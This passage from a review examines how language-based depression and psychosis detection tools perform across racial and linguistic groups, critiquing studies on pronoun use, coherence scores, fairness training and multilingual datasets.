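Later work narrowed the claim in other ways. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) combined data on 4,754 people from six laboratories in two countries and found a correlation of 0.10 between depression and the use of "I". It found no link when people spoke or wrote about impersonal subjects, and a much weaker one after accounting for a general tendency towards negative emotions, so using "I" may be a sign of distress more than of depression. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* reports no link in Korean patients with bipolar disorder, possibly because Korean speakers often leave out "I".

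Simple word counts remain influential. In the review by Fisher and colleagues, models based on word lists had the highest pooled accuracy, 86%.

### Matching 434 pairs

Rai and colleagues recruited 2,179 Black and White English speakers through the survey platform Qualtrics. They removed people with fewer than 300 words on Facebook, leaving 2,121, of whom 438 were Black. They then matched the two groups on gender and five age bands, which left 434 people in each. Matching kept nearly all the Black participants but excluded about three-quarters of the White ones.

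The matched participants had an average PHQ-9 score of 7.4, in the mild range, and 76% were women. The median White participant had written about 14,300 words and the median Black participant about 12,600, so a model had similar amounts of text to learn from in each group.

Rai and colleagues matched participants on age and gender but not on income, education or region, any of which could affect how people write. The matched design therefore rules out only age and gender as explanations for their results, although they write more generally that it rules out other variables.

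### Testing whether the markers depend on race

To test whether race changes the link between depression and a marker, such as the frequency of "I", Rai and colleagues fitted an equation of this form, with age and gender as further terms:

marker = a + b × PHQ-9 + c × race + d × (PHQ-9 × race)

Race is coded 0 for White participants and 1 for Black participants. The marker rises by b for each PHQ-9 point in White participants and by b + d in Black participants. If d clearly differs from zero, race moderates the link between PHQ-9 score and the marker. Testing each group separately would not be enough, because one of two nearly equal slopes can be significant while the other narrowly misses significance.

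Across the whole sample, people with higher PHQ-9 scores used "I" and negative words more and "we" less, as earlier research would predict. But the use of "I" rose with depression only among White participants. Black participants used "I" more overall, and their use stayed level regardless of their score. A program with a single cut-off for "I" would therefore tend to flag more Black people who are not depressed, without getting better at finding those who are.

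The use of "I" varied about as much among Black participants as among White participants, so too little variation does not explain why the Black group showed no slope.

The other markers were topics, meaning groups of words that tend to appear together. Rai and colleagues took 2,000 topics that an algorithm had found in earlier Facebook data, and 320 of them correlated with PHQ-9 scores in the matched sample. From these they picked out 23 that expressed negative emotion. Race moderated five of the 23:

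- not belonging ("weirdo", "creep")
- self-criticism ("mess", "wreck")
- worthlessness ("worthless", "crap")
- feeling anxious and misunderstood ("terrified", "shy")
- despair ("begging", "hollow")

All five markers rose with depression only in White participants. For the other 18, which include emptiness and disgust, any difference between the groups was too small to detect.

A topic that tracked depression only in Black participants would correlate with it more weakly in the combined sample, and so might not have been selected. The 23 topics are therefore useful for testing whether a marker fails to hold for Black participants, but poor for finding markers specific to that group.

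### Training on one group and testing on the other

Rai and colleagues then trained a separate model on each group to predict PHQ-9 scores. The inputs included words, phrases of up to three words, 102 word-list categories and all 2,000 topics, so the models could use markers that nobody had proposed. A second pair of models used BERT's numerical representations of text. All models were tested on people outside their training data. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores, with the share of variance explained in brackets.

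| Inputs | Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and topics | White participants | 0.392 (15.4%) | 0.132 (1.7%) |
| Words and topics | Black participants | 0.204 (4.2%) | 0.126 (1.6%) |
| BERT | White participants | 0.347 (12.0%) | 0.104 (1.1%) |
| BERT | Black participants | 0.161 (2.6%) | 0.058 (0.3%) |

The first model explained about nine times as much of the variance in depression among White participants as among Black participants. For Black participants, it predicted depression no better than a count of the word "I" does in the average study, even though it used thousands of inputs.

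With 434 people in each group, the margin of error on these correlations is about 0.09. The gap between 0.392 and 0.132 is much too large to be chance. The smaller gap between 0.204 and 0.126 could be chance, which may explain the odd result that the model trained on Black participants worked better on White ones. Gupta writes in *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* that this model failed to find any linguistic patterns in Black participants' posts. This slightly overstates the result, since a correlation of 0.126 in a group this size is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009), though it is of no practical use.

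A model trained entirely on Black participants still explained less than 2% of the variance, even though it was trained on as many people as the White model and nearly as much text. This suggests that a shortage of Black people in the training data was not the only problem. The result resembles the hypothetical group B in the first section, for whom recruiting more people did not make the marker useful.

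Most teams would train one model on both groups together, but Rai and colleagues do not report such a model. It might predict Black participants' scores somewhat better, because it would learn from twice as many people, but neither group's data contained much that helped predict those scores.

### Why the models might have failed

Rai told Otto (2024), in *Depression in Black people goes unnoticed by AI models*, that it may take more data to learn the patterns in Black people's posts. This could be true even though the groups were equal in size, because a model would need more Black participants to find a pattern if they expressed depression more weakly or in more varied ways. Training on 100, 200 and then 400 people would show whether the model's score was still rising. If it had levelled off by 400, more data of the same kind would probably not help.

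Depression might also affect aspects of speech other than word choice, such as tone or speed. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*. They tested a commercial program that analyses the sound of a voice, using recorded answers to the question "How was your day?" Among Black speakers, it detected 72% of those with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more and correctly ruled out 76% of the others. The figures for White speakers were 71% and 73%.

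These results warrant some caution because three of the five authors work for the company that makes the program, the study had no third set of recordings reserved for a final test, and the program gave no classification for about a fifth of the recordings. The program also missed a larger share of the depressed men (41%) than of the depressed women (26%), so similar results by race do not make it fair in general.

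Another possible explanation is that the PHQ-9 itself works badly for some groups. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist not involved in the study, raised this with Gupta and mentioned Black men in particular. But if Black participants' scores were mostly noise, no program could predict them, and the voice program seems to predict them as well as it predicts White speakers' scores. Men were also only about a quarter of the Black participants in the Facebook study, so a problem confined to them could not account for the whole result.

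Rai and colleagues defend the questionnaire by citing two earlier studies of measurement invariance, which means that equally depressed people from different groups give similar answers. Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox (2024), in *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, also found invariance among 1,012 multiracial Americans, but they compared people with and without White ancestry, not Black people with White people. Such tests examine how the nine answers relate to one another, so they could miss underreporting by a person who played down all nine symptoms equally and therefore looked mildly depressed. Diagnostic interviews with some of the participants would be a better check.

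Stigma is harder to test. Rai suggests that Black users may hold back on Facebook because friends, relatives and employers may read their posts. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* (Tuck, Zhu and Thompson, 2026) reports an experiment in which 457 students wrote for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest memory, assigned at random. Students with more depressive symptoms used "I" more often in the sad stories (r = 0.15) but not in the happy ones (r = −0.05). If Black participants seldom wrote about painful events on Facebook, the pronoun marker could disappear there and still be present in a diary or a conversation with a doctor.

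However, reticence alone does not explain the results very well, because we would then expect race to affect more than five of the 23 negative topics. Tuck and colleagues could not test this explanation either, because only 46 of their students were Black and they did not compare racial groups.

Rai and colleagues also offer a cultural explanation for the pronoun result. Psychologists have argued that European Americans tend to see themselves as independent, while Black Americans have a dual view of the self. "I" might then be a less direct sign of self-absorption in Black participants' posts. The Facebook data provide no test of this explanation, and it would not explain why models with thousands of other inputs also failed.

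### Evidence from spoken language

The original study was limited to one platform and two racial groups, and most of its participants were women. Rai told Gupta that someone needs to repeat it outside a public space. No direct replication seems to have appeared, and in August 2026 Tuck and colleagues still described the finding as emerging evidence. Several newer studies of speech come close to testing the finding properly, but each lacks something that a proper test would need.

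Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, used the most realistic data, 2,007 telephone calls between health plan members and their case managers. Annotators removed the part of each call in which the manager read out the PHQ-9, and the model used both the words and the sound of what remained. Its AUC was 0.81 on the 671 calls held back for testing, but the health plan supplied no information on race.

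They did compare people by the social vulnerability of their home area, an index based on factors such as poverty and crowded housing. Agreement between predicted and actual scores fell from 0.61 in the least vulnerable areas to 0.44 in the most vulnerable (1 would be perfect). Only 51 of the test calls came from the most vulnerable areas, but the larger development set showed a similar fall, from 0.61 to 0.46. Since Rai and colleagues did not match on income, some of the racial gap they found could come from differences in living conditions. The AUCs that Karlin and colleagues give for each subgroup don't help here because they are identical to two decimal places for every age, sex and type of area, which suggests the tables repeat the overall figure.

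In a smaller study, the link between depression and first-person pronouns may differ between speech and typing. *Fabla*, which describes a tool for collecting spoken diary entries, reports a correlation of 0.31 between the two in voice diaries from 73 people, and no significant correlation in typed ones. The spoken result was no longer significant after correction for the study's 36 comparisons.

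On DAIC-WOZ, the results for African American participants depend on the model. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, a model fine-tuned on the interviews identified 46% of the depressed African American participants and 71% of the depressed White ones. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model given one labelled interview as an example, did better on African American participants, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for White participants. Both results are uncertain because the data include only nine depressed African Americans. The fine-tuned model's input also included Ellie's questions, so it may have learned to rely on her follow-up questions.

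Race may also matter for conditions other than depression. *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* reports that race changed the relationship between some speech measures and symptoms.

### Balanced data and fairer training

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which helped to fund the Facebook study, called for more inclusive datasets in its summary of the study, *Mining social media to learn how race influences depression descriptions* (2024). More Black participants would help researchers choose between the explanations above and measure error rates with more confidence. But according to the summary, training only on Black participants' posts did not help, so a balanced dataset does not guarantee a model that works for both groups.

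Another approach is to change how a model learns. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* tested training a model to reduce its error on whichever group it currently performs worst on. The model then identified 74% of depressed African American participants, up from 46%. However, the published averages imply that false alarms among healthy African American participants rose from about 4% to 29%, so balanced accuracy for the group barely changed (0.71 to 0.72). Balanced accuracy for White participants fell from 0.75 to 0.65.

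A second method penalised the model for differences in error between groups. The resulting model found 98% of depressed participants in both groups, but only by also flagging about 85% of healthy participants. It scored 0.996 out of 1 for African American and White participants on the study's main measure of fairness. That measure compares only the share of depressed people found in each group, so a model that labelled everyone depressed would get a perfect score.

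## Coherence scores in psychosis: when a different way of speaking counts as a symptom

The models trained on Facebook posts could hardly tell which Black participants were depressed. In research on psychosis, the greater worry is the opposite error, that software will treat a healthy person's ordinary speech as a symptom. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually with hallucinations or delusions, and it is the central feature of schizophrenia. Clinicians diagnose it partly from thought disorder, a group of disturbances in speech. Some patients say very little, some talk at length but convey little, and others drift off topic. *Automated coherence measures fail to index thought disorder* (Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues, 2021) quotes a speaker who begins with a liking for geography, moves on to a geography teacher with black eyes, and ends by listing eye colours.

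Clinicians call this gradual slide "derailment". They use "incoherence" only for speech that stops making sense within a sentence, while most computational papers use it for a lack of connection between one sentence and the next. Coherence scores therefore come closest to measuring derailment.

Some people at high risk of psychosis show milder signs of thought disorder. Clinics identify this group mainly by weak or brief psychotic symptoms, and most people in it never develop psychosis, according to *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures* (2025). A reliable measure of early thought disorder could help clinics find the minority who will, but one that mistakes a dialect or a terse manner for thought disorder could expose healthy people to stigma and unnecessary treatment.

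### How a program scores coherence

The program first replaces each word with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers derived from a large body of text. In latent semantic analysis (LSA), the oldest of the methods used for this, words that tend to occur in the same texts get similar vectors, so "cat" ends up closer to "dog" than to "pencil". Two later methods, word2vec and GloVe, rest on the same idea. The program then averages the vectors of all the words in a sentence, which gives one vector per sentence, and compares each sentence with the next by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

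cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Here A · B is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |A| is the length of vector A. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one high for words about cooking and the other for words about travel. Sentences at (3, 1) and (2, 2) have a cosine of 8 / (3.16 × 2.83), or 0.89. A third sentence at (0, 2), entirely about travel, has a cosine of only 0.32 with the first. The coherence score is the average cosine over all neighbouring pairs of sentences.

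This average measures overlap in subject matter, which is only loosely related to making sense. Just, Haegert and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis*, point out that pointless repetition raises the score. Someone who defines fear by saying that fear is fear would look highly coherent, more so than a speaker who moves between topics for a good reason.

### From patients' interviews to predictions

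Brita Elvevåg and colleagues introduced this kind of measurement to schizophrenia research in 2007. As *The contribution of prosody to machine classification of schizophrenia* describes, they used LSA to compare patients' interview answers with the questions. The scores differed between patients and healthy volunteers and agreed to some extent with clinicians' ratings of thought disorder.

Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, compared neighbouring phrases instead of answers with questions, and sought to predict psychosis rather than diagnose it. They interviewed 34 people aged 14 to 27 at high risk of psychosis for about an hour each, then followed them for up to two and a half years, during which five developed psychosis.

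They plotted each person as a point in three-dimensional space, using three measures: the lowest coherence between any two neighbouring phrases, the length of the longest phrase, and the frequency of words such as "which". They then drew the smallest solid shape without dents that enclosed the 29 people who had stayed well, and all five who developed psychosis lay outside it.

Bedi and colleagues report 100% accuracy from a test in which they left out one person at a time, redrew the shape and checked whether that person fell inside it. The procedure they describe cannot produce this figure. Leaving out a person at a corner shrinks the shape, so that person falls outside it. A solid shape has at least four corners, so the test would wrongly flag at least four of the 29, and its accuracy could be no higher than 88%. The published figure probably describes how well the full shape separates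 people whose outcomes the team already knew. Bedi and colleagues warn that a larger, separate sample might give a lower figure.

Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018) provided that second sample in *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis*. They used recordings of 59 people in Los Angeles at high risk of psychosis, 19 of whom developed it within two years. The participants retold a story and answered questions about it, usually in fewer than 20 words at a time. These responses were too short for comparing sentences, so the researchers compared words five to eight words apart. They also tested the resulting model on Bedi's 34 participants from New York, and on 16 patients with recent psychosis and 21 healthy people from Los Angeles.

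| Test | People | Developed psychosis or already had it | Reported accuracy | Accuracy of calling everyone well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues, New York | 34 | 5 | 100% | 85% |
| Corcoran and colleagues, Los Angeles | 59 | 19 | 83% | 68% |
| Los Angeles model tested in New York | 34 | 5 | 79% | 85% |
| Los Angeles model, patients and healthy people | 37 | 16 | 72% | 57% |

In New York, the Los Angeles model identified three of the five people who developed psychosis and wrongly flagged five of the other 29. This is better than guessing, but less accurate than predicting that no one would develop psychosis. The 83% accuracy in Los Angeles is probably too high, because the team had picked 11 of the model's 14 speech measures for differing between the two outcomes in the same 59 people. The team also had to rescale and rotate the New York measurements as a group to line them up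 with those from Los Angeles, which a clinic could not do with a single new patient.

Few studies have since tried to predict psychosis this way. *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, a systematic review published in April 2026, lists three that specifically examined prediction. Bedi's and Corcoran's studies are two of them, and both include the same 34 New Yorkers. The third covered 40 people.

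It is also unclear how much coherence contributed. When Bedi and colleagues related their three measures to participants' rated symptoms, the best-fitting combination weighted the length of the longest phrase at −0.68, the use of words such as "which" at −0.54 and coherence at only −0.02. Participants with more severe symptoms mostly spoke in shorter and simpler phrases.

### Where the idea of normal speech comes from

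A coherence score of 0.81 indicates health or illness only relative to a normative standard, a pattern of language that somebody has decided counts as normal. In these studies, that standard comes partly from choices that look purely technical.

The text used to build the word vectors can lower a speaker's coherence score. Bedi and Corcoran both used vectors built from a collection of educational materials, and later teams used Wikipedia or Google News. If two words often occur together in a community's conversation but seldom in textbooks, a person who uses them in neighbouring sentences will get a lower score than the connection deserves. Words missing from the reference text usually drop out of the calculation. Just and colleagues found that the words their vectors did not cover included rare technical terms and words patients had invented. Dialect words could be lost in the same way.

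The control group is another source of bias. *Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis* (Morgan, Diederen and colleagues, 2021) compared 25 people at high risk of psychosis and 16 patients in a first episode with 13 healthy volunteers in London. The volunteers averaged 18.4 years of education, against about 13 in the other two groups. Any measure that picks up educated speech could therefore distinguish the volunteers by their education rather than by signs of psychosis.

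Clinicians' ratings add a third standard, the listener's own. Just and colleagues suggest that raters respond both to jumps between topics and to how hard a speaker is to follow. A rater who does not know the speaker's dialect may find it harder to follow. The interview that most high-risk studies use has a similar weakness, because it asks participants whether other people have difficulty understanding them, and the answer depends on who those people are. If such ratings are biased, a program that agrees with them perfectly will be biased too.

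### Thirteen scores and 77 speakers

Hitczenko and colleagues studied what affects coherence scores. They recruited 36 people at high risk of psychosis and 41 healthy controls, aged 16 to 30, in the Chicago area. Each participant told four short stories, about a challenge, a defining memory, a turning point and an unusual experience. Professionals transcribed the recordings.

The team calculated coherence in 13 ways: 12 paired one of three sets of word vectors with one of four averaging methods, and the other used a method that produces sentence vectors directly. Three of the 13 scores were significantly lower in the high-risk group, all based on GloVe. At a 5% threshold, 13 independent measures unrelated to risk would produce at least one false positive about half the time. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.4%, and none of the three results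 met that threshold. The published p-values also come from one-sided tests, which can detect only lower scores in the high-risk group. In two-sided tests, only one of the 13 scores would have been significant, even without correction.

The differences were also small. On the score that Hitczenko and colleagues examined most closely, the high-risk group averaged 0.81 and the controls 0.82, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03, so the two groups overlapped almost completely. None of the thirteen related measures of how fast a speaker drifts from the opening sentence separated the groups. In earlier studies, too, some scores separated the groups and others did not, but which ones did so varied from study to study.

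If the scores measured thought disorder, people whom interviewers rated as more disorganised should score lower. In the main analysis, no score correlated significantly with any of six symptom ratings. The correlation with disorganised communication, the rating closest to what a coherence score is meant to capture, was −0.08. An appendix gives the same six correlations for the other two GloVe scores. One of these correlations just reached significance (r = −0.34, p = 0.049), which is unsurprising among 18 tests.

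This is weaker evidence against the scores than the paper's title implies. With 36 people, a correlation has to be about 0.33 in size to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. Nobody was rated above 3 out of 6 for disorganised communication, which left little variation to detect. All 18 correlations were in the expected direction, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because the three scores are so similar. The data are about as consistent with a weak relation between the scores and symptoms as with no relation.

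Coherence scores correlated much more strongly with sentence length (r = 0.66). People who spoke in longer sentences scored higher, and length accounted for 44% of the variation in scores between people. Scores also rose with performance on a word-reading test (r = 0.36), on which the controls did better.

To test whether sentence length alone could produce the difference between the groups, Hitczenko and colleagues replaced every word in the transcripts with a random one, kept the sentence lengths, and recalculated the scores. They did this 1,000 times, and the controls still scored as more coherent every time. The controls' sentences averaged 31 words and the high-risk group's averaged 29, which was enough to create a gap in the scores. But only 3.9% of the random versions had a larger gap than the real transcripts, and for one of the other GloVe scores none did, so what people said seems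 to have contributed too.

### Why longer sentences score higher

Length can raise a coherence score without any difference in meaning, as a simple model shows. Words in ordinary speech have something in common, partly because frequent words such as "the" and "was" appear everywhere. Suppose each word's vector is a common part C plus noise in a random direction for each word. Let k be the average squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of C.

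Averaging the n words of a sentence leaves C unchanged, but the noise partly cancels out, and its squared length shrinks from k|C|² to k|C|²/n. The squared length of the sentence's vector is then about |C|²(1 + k/n). The noise in one sentence is unrelated to the noise in the next, so the product A · B is about |C|². For two sentences of n words each, this gives:

cos(A, B) ≈ |C|² / (|C|² × (1 + k/n)) = 1 / (1 + k/n)

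With k = 5, sentences of 26 words score 0.84 and sentences of 32 words score 0.86. These were the average sentence lengths of the Black and White speakers in the Chicago study. The model has no topics, so the longer sentences are no better connected. They score higher only because averaging over more words removes more noise.

The value of 5 is illustrative, and the real effect was smaller. In a regression that also included race and the reading test, each extra word added about 0.001 to the score, so six words would add 0.006, about a quarter of the difference in the example.

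Under the model, one possible remedy is SIF, one of the four averaging methods, because it subtracts a direction that all the sentences share, which should remove much of C. In the Chicago data, the SIF scores were all close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.08, as the model predicts, and none of them separated the two groups. Subtracting the shared direction may not be enough, however, because Morgan and colleagues used SIF and still found higher coherence in people with longer sentences.

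Newer methods did not solve the problem either. Hitczenko and colleagues tried ELMo, a language model that adjusts a word's vector to its context, and the correlation with length was 0.67. When they used BERT to estimate how likely each sentence was to follow the one before, the correlation fell to 0.31 but was still significant. Neither method separated the high-risk group from the controls.

Sentence length in a transcript depends on the transcriber as well as the speaker, because speech has no punctuation. If one transcriber writes a story as sentences of 32 words and another splits each of them in half, the model's score falls from 0.86 to 0.76 for the same recording. In *Validation of natural language processing methods capturing semantic incoherence*, Just, Bröcker and colleagues (2023) set rules in advance, such as always starting a new sentence when a conjunction like "and" joined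 two main clauses. Without such rules, a group would look less coherent if its transcribers happened to write shorter sentences.

Short sentences may themselves be a sign of illness, so correcting for length could discard useful evidence. Bedi and colleagues included the length of the longest phrase in their model because people developing psychosis often speak less. In Morgan's study, patients in a first episode used shorter sentences than controls when describing pictures. A team that finds sentence length informative can report it as a separate measure. Clinicians would then know what the program had measured, and could consider whether a patient was ill, reserved or from a place where people speak in short sentences.

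### Lower scores for Black speakers

Black participants in the Chicago study had lower coherence scores than White participants. When Hitczenko and colleagues entered race, reading score and sentence length into one regression, only sentence length was significant (p = 0.009), which suggests that the racial difference came mostly from differences in sentence length. With only about 50 Black and White participants, the regression could not rule out a separate effect of race.

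Only seven of the 41 controls were Black, so there is little evidence about healthy Black speakers. Black people also made up 37% of the high-risk group but 17% of the controls. Some of the overall racial difference could therefore reflect risk of psychosis, and some of the difference between the high-risk group and the controls could reflect race.

Lower scores could still do harm even if shorter sentences explain them, because a clinic would see the score and not the regression. By the published coefficient, six fewer words per sentence lower the score by about 0.006, and the controls' scores had a standard deviation of 0.03. If scores are normally distributed, a cut-off that flags 10% of healthy people who average 32 words per sentence would flag about 14% of those who average 26. Because the coefficient is rounded, the 14% could be anywhere from 12% to 16%, and the small sample adds more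 uncertainty. An increase of this size would be hard to notice in a single clinic but would affect many people if a health system used the score for screening.

The same researchers described the finding more strongly later that year in an editorial, *Racial and Ethnic Biases in Computational Approaches to Psychopathology*. In the paper, they had written that coherence "may be correlated with racial identity", mentioned the seven controls and called for a larger study. In the editorial, they wrote that the methods rated Black speakers as less coherent whether or not they were at risk, and tended to rate Black participants without symptoms as having speech "consistent with thought disorder". They moved the role of sentence length to a footnote and left out the number of controls. The stronger wording also fits poorly with the rest of the paper, in which they set no cut-off for thought disorder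 and argued that the scores do not measure it.

The editorial's concern is still reasonable, because clinicians already misdiagnose Black Americans with schizophrenia at disproportionately high rates. It also cites evidence that a screening questionnaire predicts psychosis risk less accurately for Black than for White young people. A low coherence score could make such errors worse by appearing to confirm them. For example, a clinician might find a Black patient hard to follow and suspect schizophrenia, and a program might then report low coherence. Both judgements may be responses to the same unfamiliar way of speaking, so the score may not be independent evidence for the diagnosis.

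Over-diagnosis could also make a biased score look accurate. If healthy Black people are more likely than healthy White people to end up in a study's patient group, any measure that gives Black speakers lower scores will help separate patients from controls, which the researchers would count as a success.

Automatic transcription could add further errors. Hitczenko and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues in which speech-recognition programs made about twice as many errors on Black speakers as on White speakers. Those programs are now old and the ratio may not hold for current ones, so a clinic would have to measure the errors of its own software. A misrecognised word can move a sentence's vector away from those of neighbouring sentences, and a missed word shortens the sentence. Both would tend to lower coherence. Automatic transcription cannot explain the Chicago result,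 because people transcribed those recordings, but a program for routine use would almost certainly rely on it.

Even transcripts made by people may be less complete for one group than for another. Morgan and colleagues found more inaudible passages in the picture descriptions of people at high risk of psychosis than in those of controls, although adjusting for this did not change their results.

### Evidence that the scores measure something

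The best evidence in favour of coherence scores comes from people who already have a diagnosis, whose symptoms are stronger and vary more. In Berlin, Just and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 patients with marked thought disorder, 20 patients without it and 20 healthy people about four emotions. Among the patients, lower coherence was associated with higher ratings of thought disorder and explained 9.8% of the variation in them. The scores therefore have some relation to thought disorder, at least in established illness.

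Just and colleagues found that coherence no longer helped to distinguish patients with thought disorder from healthy people once the model included counts of invented words, pronouns and names that could refer to more than one person, and words of contrast such as "but" and "although". The fuller model classified 75% of the healthy people correctly, compared with 25% for a model that used only coherence and repetition.

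Coherence scores could be redundant, but Just and colleagues prefer the explanation that raters notice invented words and unclear references while tolerating remote associations, so a program may detect something raters miss. This could explain why coherence seemed to predict psychosis in people with few obvious symptoms. Supporting this explanation would require showing that the scores predict later illness better than ratings do, and the evidence for that is still mostly the small studies by Bedi and Corcoran.

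The 2023 study by Just and colleagues tested this in 71 German-speaking patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder. They calculated four scores by combining two types of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe, with two definitions of coherence. All four were lower in patients with more negative symptoms, such as flat emotion and withdrawal, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.31. Only the two word2vec scores also correlated with disorganisation (−0.31 and −0.36), even though coherence scores are supposed to measure that symptom. None of the four predicted how the 54 patients who returned six months later were doing, once the team adjusted for their initial condition.

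The scores were not significantly related to verbal intelligence or years of education in this sample, which is reassuring after the Chicago reading-test result. They depended more on the choice of word vectors than is desirable in a medical test. GloVe and word2vec scores for the same patients correlated at only 0.58 under the more common definition of coherence, although both sets of vectors came largely from German web text. The study had no healthy controls and does not report participants' ethnicity.

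Morgan and colleagues found lower coherence in both high-risk people and first-episode patients than in control volunteers. When the team adjusted for education or IQ, the difference remained for the patients but was no longer significant for the high-risk group. It disappeared for the patients too when the team adjusted for scores on a test of how many digits a person can keep in mind.

Such adjustments are hard to interpret because psychosis often begins in late adolescence and can interrupt schooling or impair memory. Adjusting for education may therefore remove part of the effect of the illness. Recruiting volunteers with a similar education would be better than correcting for a five-year gap afterwards, but even that would not separate the causes completely. In Morgan's study, the differences in coherence also depended on the task. They were clearest when people described pictures and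 were not significant when people talked freely.

### Length controls, reporting and newer models

The simplest safeguard is to publish sentence length next to every coherence score. A team can also repeat the random-word check on its own transcripts, which needs no new participants. Subtracting each speaker's average random-word score from their real coherence score would then remove the effect of length in the model above, while leaving any effect of what the person said.

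Hitczenko and colleagues ask researchers to report how their measures relate to race, gender, education and income in every study, and to investigate the reasons for any relation they find. Corcoran and colleagues had already checked for some of these relations and found no association between their speech measures and gender, ethnicity or parents' social status. This result is evidence against a general racial bias, but they compared White participants with everyone else, which could hide a difference specific to Black speakers.

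*Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia* (Deneault, Dumais and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, including one that measured the organisation and content of speech repeatedly in groups of 47 and 101 people. Its measures differed by education, income and race. Another study used short videos that 35 people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder had recorded of themselves, and its measure of paranoia was more valid for White and for female participants. Reporting average scores by group would reveal differences in the scores but not in their validity. To find differences in validity, researchers have to check separately in each group whether the score tracks symptoms, as Rai and colleagues did for depression on Facebook.

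Recent work has moved away from treating similarity in meaning as coherence. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (2026) compared the average similarity of consecutive words with people's ratings of coherence. Similarity based on older word vectors had no significant relation to the ratings. With BERT, greater similarity went with higher coherence in English but lower coherence in Chinese, so it is risky to apply such measures across languages. The study concludes that this kind of similarity does not indicate coherence. Because it compared words instead of sentences, the result does not apply directly to Bedi's method, though that method rests on the same assumption.

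Other teams measure coherence in several ways at once, as Çokal, Aloraini and colleagues (2025) do in *Three dimensions of speech coherence in people with early psychosis*, or combine it with other features. In their editorial *Natural language processing and artificial intelligence tools*, Dufor, Nikzad and colleagues (2025) argue that most language markers, used alone, are not specific to schizophrenia. They describe a model that classified people as not at risk, at risk or in a first episode with 82% accuracy. Coherence, filled pauses and the frequency of "I" contributed to its accuracy.

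Combining features may well improve predictions, but each feature can differ between groups. If Black speakers use "I" more often in speech, as they did on Facebook, adding this count to a coherence score would give a program a second way to misjudge a healthy Black speaker.

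## Missing languages and patients, and the collections meant to add them

The Black and White speakers in the Chicago study of coherence shared a language and were well enough to tell a researcher four stories. But most people in the world do not speak English, and some patients are too ill, too quiet or too suspicious to be recorded. Researchers then train models without examples of how these people express illness.

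### 108 datasets in 25 languages

More than three-fifths of the text datasets from outside social media are in English. For *A Survey on Multilingual Mental Disorders Detection from Social Media Data*, Bucur, Zampieri and colleagues (2025) searched for social-media datasets in other languages. They found 405 studies, dropped 215 whose abstracts mentioned English or named no language, read the rest, and kept 108 datasets in 25 languages.

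By their count, 25 of the datasets are in Chinese, 11 in Arabic and 10 in Spanish. The amount of digital text and software available in a language poorly predicts how many datasets it has. Thai has nine, while French, one of the best-resourced languages, has one, from a paper that also covers German and Italian. Cantonese, Norwegian and Sinhala are the only low-resource languages on the list, with six datasets between them. The list includes no datasets in Swahili, Hausa or Amharic.

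Anyone can download 23 of the datasets. Another 15 are available from their makers on request, four are available under an agreement, and four are closed. The papers on the other 62 give no information about availability. The 23 open datasets concern depression, suicide or anorexia, so researchers studying schizophrenia in languages other than English have no dataset they can download freely.

Most of the labels come from people who read and judged the posts, but many papers do not state who these readers were or whether they were native speakers. This matters because a reader from another culture may take a conventional expression of distress literally.

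### Expressions that a word list misses

A Spanish speaker in Latin America may complain of "nervios", a term that covers both emotional and bodily symptoms. People who have these symptoms often have an anxiety or mood disorder too. The literal English translation, "nerves", suggests stage fright, so a program that translated the word and looked it up in an English list would probably treat it as mild nervousness.

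Other people describe their distress mainly as physical symptoms. Bucur and colleagues cite research in which some people play down low mood and report pain or fatigue instead, because those complaints are more socially acceptable. Counting sad words would not flag a post about an aching back. Questionnaire labels would only partly help, since the PHQ-9 covers tiredness but not pain.

The word "I", the best-known marker of depression, fails in some languages for a grammatical reason. In Romanian, "sunt obosit" means "I am tired" but has no word for "I", because the rest of the phrase makes clear who is tired. Chinese speakers can also leave the pronoun out. Studies of Chinese and Romanian speakers have found no link between "I" and depression. Translating their posts into English would not help, because the translation would add the missing "I" and the count would reflect English grammar.

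Another gap is in resources on metaphors. English speakers often describe depression as a weight, as darkness or as being shut inside something, and researchers have used these metaphors to predict mental states. Bucur and colleagues found no comparable resources in other languages, apart from some work on Spanish.

A word list that treats self-criticism as a symptom may also flag people who are well, because people in East Asian settings often regard self-criticism as a sign of healthy functioning.

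Culture affects the labels as well as the words. People in collectivist cultures, which give more weight to the group than to the individual, tend to reveal less about themselves online, so datasets built from users' public statements of their diagnoses will miss more of the people there who are ill. The pattern is not uniform, since Koreans share personal information less often than Americans but in more depth.

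Non-native speakers of English tend to keep intimate disclosures for their first language, and their disclosures in that language are more often negative. A program that reads only their English posts would therefore miss the more negative part of their writing.

Much of this evidence compares very broad groups, such as "Western" and "Asian" people. Bucur and colleagues also point out that most cross-cultural studies examined people from different countries who wrote in English. Such studies cannot establish how these people would describe their distress in their first language.

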